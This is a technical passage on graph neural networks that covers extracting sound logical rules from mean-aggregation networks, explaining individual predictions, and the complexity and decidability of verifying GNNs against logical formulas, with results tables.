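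For example, suppose the rule "some survey cites x → Landmark(x)" is sound for a mean network. Let one survey and m papers without any colour cite x. The rule applies, so the final value of x is at least t for every m. As m grows, the survey's share of the mean goes to 0. Since the activation functions are continuous, the final value of x approaches that of a paper whose only citing paper has no colour, so that value is also at least t. The rule without the survey condition, "some paper cites x → Landmark(x)", is therefore sound too.

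This leaves finitely many rules to check. For WN18RR, with 11 relations as colours and the four edge types of the pair encoding, there are 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448. Checking one takes a single run of the network, on a graph where x has the required colours and one colourless neighbour. Morris and Horrocks checked all of them for the WordNet datasets and only the shorter rules for the others. Their results include LUBM, a dataset about universities in which the task is to label nodes:

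| Dataset | Accuracy, any weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1 | 91.5 | 11.6 |
| WN-hier | 99.5 | 99.8 | 22.6 |
| WN-sym | 99.4 | 100 | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2 | 71.6 | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 136 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 1 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 0 |

Some of the sound rules are absurd. For example, one network trained on LUBM learned that everything is a publication. Publications have no incoming edges in this dataset, so the network gives that label to any node it receives no information about. Reading the extracted rule reveals this mistake, which does not show up on the test set.

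The networks probably learned more than the low number for WN-sym suggests. The theorem covers all graphs, but in the pair encoding every pair (a,b) has exactly one neighbour of the type that leads to its reverse, (b,a), and the mean of a single value is that value. A mean network can therefore predict R(a,b) whenever R(b,a) is in the data, so the symmetry rule can be sound for every dataset even though it fails on graphs that do not encode one. The same caveat applies to the edges that R-GCNs predict, because the graphs that break the rules may not encode a dataset. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) studies the rules of monotonic networks that predict edges with a decoder instead.

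Morris and Horrocks can also explain any single prediction of a mean network without negative weights. Their rule describes everything within L steps of x and requires x and the other nodes to have *at most* as many neighbours as they have now. A new neighbour that lowered a mean would therefore make the body false. The rules for LUBM had 25 conditions on average, which makes them hard to read, but simple rules of the kind in the theorem explained all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

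### Checking a network against a formula

Verification checks whether a network can ever violate a given property. Nunn and colleagues list four questions about a network and a formula φ: whether the network accepts exactly the nodes that satisfy φ, only nodes that satisfy φ, all nodes that satisfy φ, or at least one node that satisfies φ. If φ describes a situation in which "true" is forbidden, the last question is whether the network gives a forbidden answer on any graph.

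All four questions reduce to *satisfiability*, the question of whether a formula is true at some node of some graph. Take the recommendation network from the section on aggregation, which should reject anyone if more than a third of their friends play the tuba. First translate the network into a formula ψ of K#, the logic with linear inequalities. Then check whether

ψ and #true < 3 × #tubaplayer

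is satisfiable. If it is, the network recommends someone with too many tuba-playing friends.

The original Landmark network, for example, labels x a landmark when 2 × 1_Award + #Survey ≥ 3, where #Survey counts the surveys that cite x. A paper that no survey cites cannot become a landmark, because setting #Survey to 0 leaves 2 × 1_Award ≥ 3, and 1_Award is at most 1. With more layers, the search must also determine whether neighbours of the required kinds can exist, then their neighbours, and so on.

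For networks with truncated ReLU and no readout, this search always comes to an end. Nunn and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for whole-number weights, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input, although the running time may be far longer. Benedikt, Lu and Tan, in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, independently prove a similar result for fractional weights. They also map out other cases of the question "does the network accept any node of any graph?":

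| Activation function | No readout, edges in one direction | No readout, both directions | Readout, one direction | Readout, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | open | undecidable |
| ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

NEXPTIME-complete problems are decidable, but no algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every network, however long it runs. A node receives information along the edges that leave it and, in networks that use both directions, also along the edges that enter it. The results for both directions also hold on undirected graphs.

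### What a global readout changes

With a readout and edges in both directions, a network can check arithmetic. Benedikt and colleagues use this to encode Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can do this for all equations.

In the encoding, the value of a variable is the number of nodes of some colour. To express green = red × blue, the formula requires that

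- every red node has edges to as many green nodes as there are blue nodes in the graph
- every green node has an edge from exactly one red node

For 6 = 2 × 3, there are two red nodes, three blue nodes and six green nodes, and each red node has edges to three green nodes. The first condition needs a readout, because it compares the number of a node's neighbours with a count over the whole graph. The second needs incoming edges. Similar conditions express addition, so for every system of equations there is a network that accepts some node exactly if the system has a solution. A general verification algorithm would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

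Some cases with a readout remain decidable. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that satisfiability for K# with an added operator for counting over the whole graph is NEXPTIME-complete on directed graphs. K# counts neighbours in one direction only, so this result addresses the case marked "open" in the table. The notes list an efficient implementation as an open question.

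*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) considers quantized networks, which store each number in a small, fixed number of bits and so cannot represent arbitrarily large counts. Verification is decidable even with a readout, but the readout raises the complexity from PSPACE-complete to NEXPTIME-complete, or to coNEXPTIME-complete when the question is whether all nodes have a property.

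Running a network with a readout is much easier than verifying it. To run it, one can add a relation that joins every pair of nodes and use a network without a readout instead. This does not help with verification, because the search would also consider graphs in which the added relation is missing some pairs.
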